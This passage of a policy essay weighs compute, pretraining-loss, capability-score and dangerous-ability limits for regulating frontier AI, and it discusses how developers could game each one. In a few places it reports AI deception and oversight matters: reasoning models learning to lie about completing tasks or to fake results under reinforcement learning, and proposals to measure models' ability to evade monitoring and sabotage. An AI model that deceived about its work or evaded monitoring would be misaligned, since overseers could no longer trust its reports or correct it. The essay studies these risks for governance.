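The test would be easier with more models, and forecasters expect many more. Epoch AI's forecast assumed spending on the largest runs would keep growing at its past rate. Its low and high scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many models they release and how many developers stay close to the leader.

| Forecast | Limit | By | Models above the limit |
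|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios: 10–80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios: 61–528) |

Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or have many users, and only if they involve a new training run. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. A regulator might count them separately, so the legal total could be higher. The number of models above the lower limit, 10^25, seems to be growing. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass that limit within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

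These forecasts can't reliably serve as the missing baseline, because a shortfall wouldn't show that developers were staying just below the limit. If Epoch AI expected 30 models above 10^26 and only 12 appeared, the other 18 might be just below it, and Kumar and Manning themselves warn that legal requirements could discourage developers from releasing models above a threshold. But 12 is within Epoch AI's own range for the start of 2027, and better training methods would cause the same shortfall.

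The forecasts are more useful for judging when there will be enough models to test for clustering. In Kumar and Manning's figures, a little under half of the models above 10^25 are also above 10^26. If the number of models declines smoothly between the two limits, 8 to 21 models should fall between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25 by the end of 2028. That is enough to detect a strong response to the limit using exact compute figures, but not using outside estimates.

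The Commission will have the best figures, but the notices it receives could show only a shortage of models just above 10^25. To see an excess below it, the Commission would have to request information from developers of slightly smaller models. Because developers would declare all these figures themselves, officials would need to check them against invoices and logs, much as Askenazy and colleagues used payroll records, to find out whether a developer had trained a smaller model or only picked a lower estimate.

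## Limits set in pretraining loss or capability scores

Anthropic says that better methods kept most of its 2026 Claude models below 10^26 operations. Using less compute would not have exempted them from a limit on capability, which applies to any model that reaches a given level. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Other proposals use test scores or specific dangerous abilities.

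### From probabilities to perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4 ≈ 0.80

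A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, explains, so here it is:

e^0.805 ≈ 2.24

On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A limit in one unit converts directly into the other.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a set of its internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.876 for the much later GPT-4.5. The gap is small for such different models, and an error of 0.01 would be nearly a tenth of it.

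Lower loss means a better model, so a developer complies with a loss limit by keeping its model's loss above it. A developer hiding a violation would declare a loss higher than the true figure.

### Pachocki's proposal

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for AI companies to slow down together, but it was unclear how to measure their speed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction should be more informative than progress in any particular skill.

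In the plan Kaplan describes, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. In an invented example, the limit might be a loss of 0.80 on an agreed text, and the milestone a monitoring system that catches 99% of staged sabotage attempts. A company whose next model was heading for 0.79 would have to hold it at 0.80 until its monitoring met the milestone.

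The EU and California let developers cross their thresholds but impose added duties on those that do. Pachocki's limits would instead stop developers for a time, so all the leading ones might wait just short of the same figure. Such a cluster would mean that the limit was working, whereas a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers were avoiding scrutiny.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including two from staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ajeya Cotra thinks perplexity is a natural measure for setting limits. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus doubts that it is exactly right but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency explains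 much of the recent progress. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, regulators would have trouble choosing a limit even if everyone measured loss honestly.

### What the two companies' curves show

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and the training that follows pretraining. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and was lower still in a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

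Part of this shape may come from how it was measured. OpenAI says it had only a small amount of text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this distorted the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for that.

Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a sharply lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Both companies therefore seem to be getting large gains from pretraining again, which makes a loss limit more relevant than it would have been in 2024.

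The two curves can't show which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and some code is easier to predict. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, says readers can compare only the slopes.

Loss per token also depends on how a model's vocabulary splits the text. Suppose another model splits the four-token text above into eight shorter tokens and predicts the whole text equally well. The total loss of 3.22 is now spread over eight tokens, so the loss per token falls to 0.40 and the perplexity to 1.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need to use the same text. If they published it, it would end up in training data. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test on each company's premises.

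### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models differ even more.

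| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. But GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had the extended reasoning training behind o1 and o3. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide for comparing models only when their later training is similar.

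Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws are largely based on the assumption that stronger models will come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning. A limit on pretraining loss would depend on that assumption more than the EU's compute threshold does, because the EU also counts a developer's later training.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the figure. oaoage mentions how a company arranges its training and formats the test. For example, a developer could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the loss on code stayed high but the finished model could still program well. Or the developer could test the model on code with unusual spacing, which is harder to predict. A reported loss of 0.81 instead of 0.80 would be enough to pass. Outsiders would struggle to prove that anything was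 wrong, because most products have been through reinforcement learning and outsiders rarely have access to the raw model that companies measure.

His remaining objection is that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. A company that has reached the limit still has chips and engineers, and would probably put them into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. That displacement might make things worse, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so a model can learn to fake them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Developers can therefore reduce this behaviour, but a company under pressure to get all its progress from reinforcement learning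 might be less willing to take the time.

These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes the limits Pachocki proposed as based partly on perplexity, so how strongly the objections apply to them depends largely on the other measurements.

Kaplan proposes instead to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no established science yet of alignment, which means making AI reliably act as intended. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete measure.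 Kaplan's reply lists what to measure, but a limit would also need agreed figures.

### A common scale for capability

The best-known public scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Models rarely take all the same tests, so Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test. The expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(-a × (C − D)))

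On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the results at once, and fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index like this measures progress that doesn't show up in loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the index rose from 126 to 152 while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. The index also reflects better methods, which a compute limit doesn't account for. Epoch AI combines it with compute data to estimate how much of the progress comes from better software.

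But the scores are imprecise. If a law had set its limit at 150 at the end of 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro would have been clearly above it by Epoch AI's figures. Seven other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had uncertainty ranges that included 150. The range for GPT-5.2 ran from 149 to 157. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so that eight-point range equals about half a year of progress.

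A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort setting, which a regulator would have to specify. Epoch AI, for instance, lists o3 at high reasoning effort. Users may later find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools, which would raise its score after it had passed as safe.

Although a developer can estimate compute in advance, it can't run capability tests until it has a model. By then it has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally.

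### Dangerous abilities as limits

Some limits apply to a single capability. In their safety frameworks, AI companies specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by having novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

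OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025, after 5,000 hours of adversarial testing with partners including the American and British AI safety institutes, OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could do this. It could have argued that the model was below the threshold, but it treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards. Because OpenAI could still sell the model, it lost much less by being cautious than it would have under a ban.

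*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a stricter consequence when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. They resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Because the others also pause, a developer can report a bad result without falling behind, so it has less reason to hide one. Its competitors, though, would have good reason to dispute the result. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines pacing by capability, as influencing when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

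Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits that it lists. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalise existing AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

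A limit defined by a trait gives developers no number to stay just below, so researchers could not look for clustering. Developers could instead dispute the definition, with their lawyers arguing that a model does not quite have the trait. Because the bill would forbid such systems outright, winning that dispute would be worth much more money to a developer than winning one over whether it must file a report.

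### Scores that companies choose

Published scores depend on choices that readers may not notice. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but it used only the 477 of the test's 500 tasks that worked on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5%. On another test, OpenAI replaced the standard automatic marker with a different model because the standard one often marked answers wrongly. OpenAI disclosed both choices and gave sensible reasons, but whether GPT-5 exceeded a legal limit of 73% would have depended on how the 23 omitted tasks were counted.

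Companies can also withhold some of their test results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could test variants this way and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

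Choosing which score to report can change the result a lot, even when every score is measured honestly. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will on average score about 20 points above their true level. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could report the worst score, which would on average be about 20 points too low.

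A selected score, unlike a false label on a laser pointer, is a real measurement. A meter shows at once that a label is false, but someone who checks a selected score may get a result close enough to it that the difference looks like chance. Both have the same effect on a limit, because the stated figure is below it and the true figure is above it.

AI companies currently want high scores because they attract customers. A capability limit would give companies a reason to score low on official tests while still advertising high scores. Sellers of laser pointers have likewise both understated and overstated their products' power. A regulator could compare what a company reports with what it tells customers, but this wouldn't work for models used only internally, which the company has no need to advertise.

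*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A capability limit needs evidence that a model can't do something, and a test stops providing that evidence once every strong model passes it.

### Who measures each unit

| Unit | Who measures it | When the figure is known | Response it makes easiest |
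|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, from its own records | Estimated before training | Incidental compliance, as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | The developer, on a text it chooses | Forecast before pretraining, measured during it | Displacement into reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Anyone with access to the model, which before release means the developer and its guests | After training | False declaration, by reporting the weakest results |
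| One dangerous ability | The developer and testers it invites | After training, usually before release | Staying under, by leaving relevant material out of training |

A developer that stays under a capability limit by removing advanced virology from its training data has achieved the limit's purpose if the model really becomes less useful for a biological attack. A pointer maker who lowered the power from 30 mW to 0.9 mW would also have achieved the purpose of the laser limit. Trimming a training run by a tenth to stay under a compute threshold barely changes the risk. The more directly a limit measures the potential for harm, the less it matters if people respond by keeping just below it. However, the most direct measures are also the hardest to take early, and the developer usually knows the result before anyone else does.

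### Combining units

Regulators could use each measure at the stage where it works best. They could use a compute estimate before training to choose which runs to watch, loss during pretraining to check whether a model was stronger than its compute suggested, and capability tests afterwards to decide which safeguards it needed. A developer that used better methods to stay below 10^26 operations would still face the tests if its model's loss was low.

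A rule that applies when any one measure crosses its limit is much harder to escape than one that applies only when all of them do. The first American chip rule applied only to chips that met both its conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by bringing a chip below one of the limits. Suppose each of three measures misses 30% of dangerous models, independently of the others. A rule triggered by any one of them would miss about 3% of dangerous models, while a rule that required all three would miss about 66%.

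Flagging a model when any one measure exceeds its limit also produces more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, this rule flags 27% of them. That may be acceptable when flagged models only have to be reported, but hardly when they are banned. Real measures also miss some of the same dangerous models, so combining them would help less than in this example. For instance, neither training compute nor pretraining loss reflects the extra computation a model can do while answering.

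Some proposed measures apply to a whole company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more of the chips serve customers. Companies would log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

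A company could not get around this rule by splitting a large run into several small ones, because all of them count towards the share. Better methods would still weaken the rule over time. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves the company with about a third of its research compute. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, as Nesov guesses they did in 2026, the company would be back to its old pace in about 13 months.

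Dean and Larsen expect companies to game this measure too. Executives might lie, staff might hide work from executives, or a company might classify capability research as something else without anyone lying outright. They consider their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

All these combinations need someone outside the company to see the evidence. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff, but an earlier exercise suggests that the public would see little of the most informative evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then removed most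 of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, but other researchers can't check most of what its conclusions rest on.
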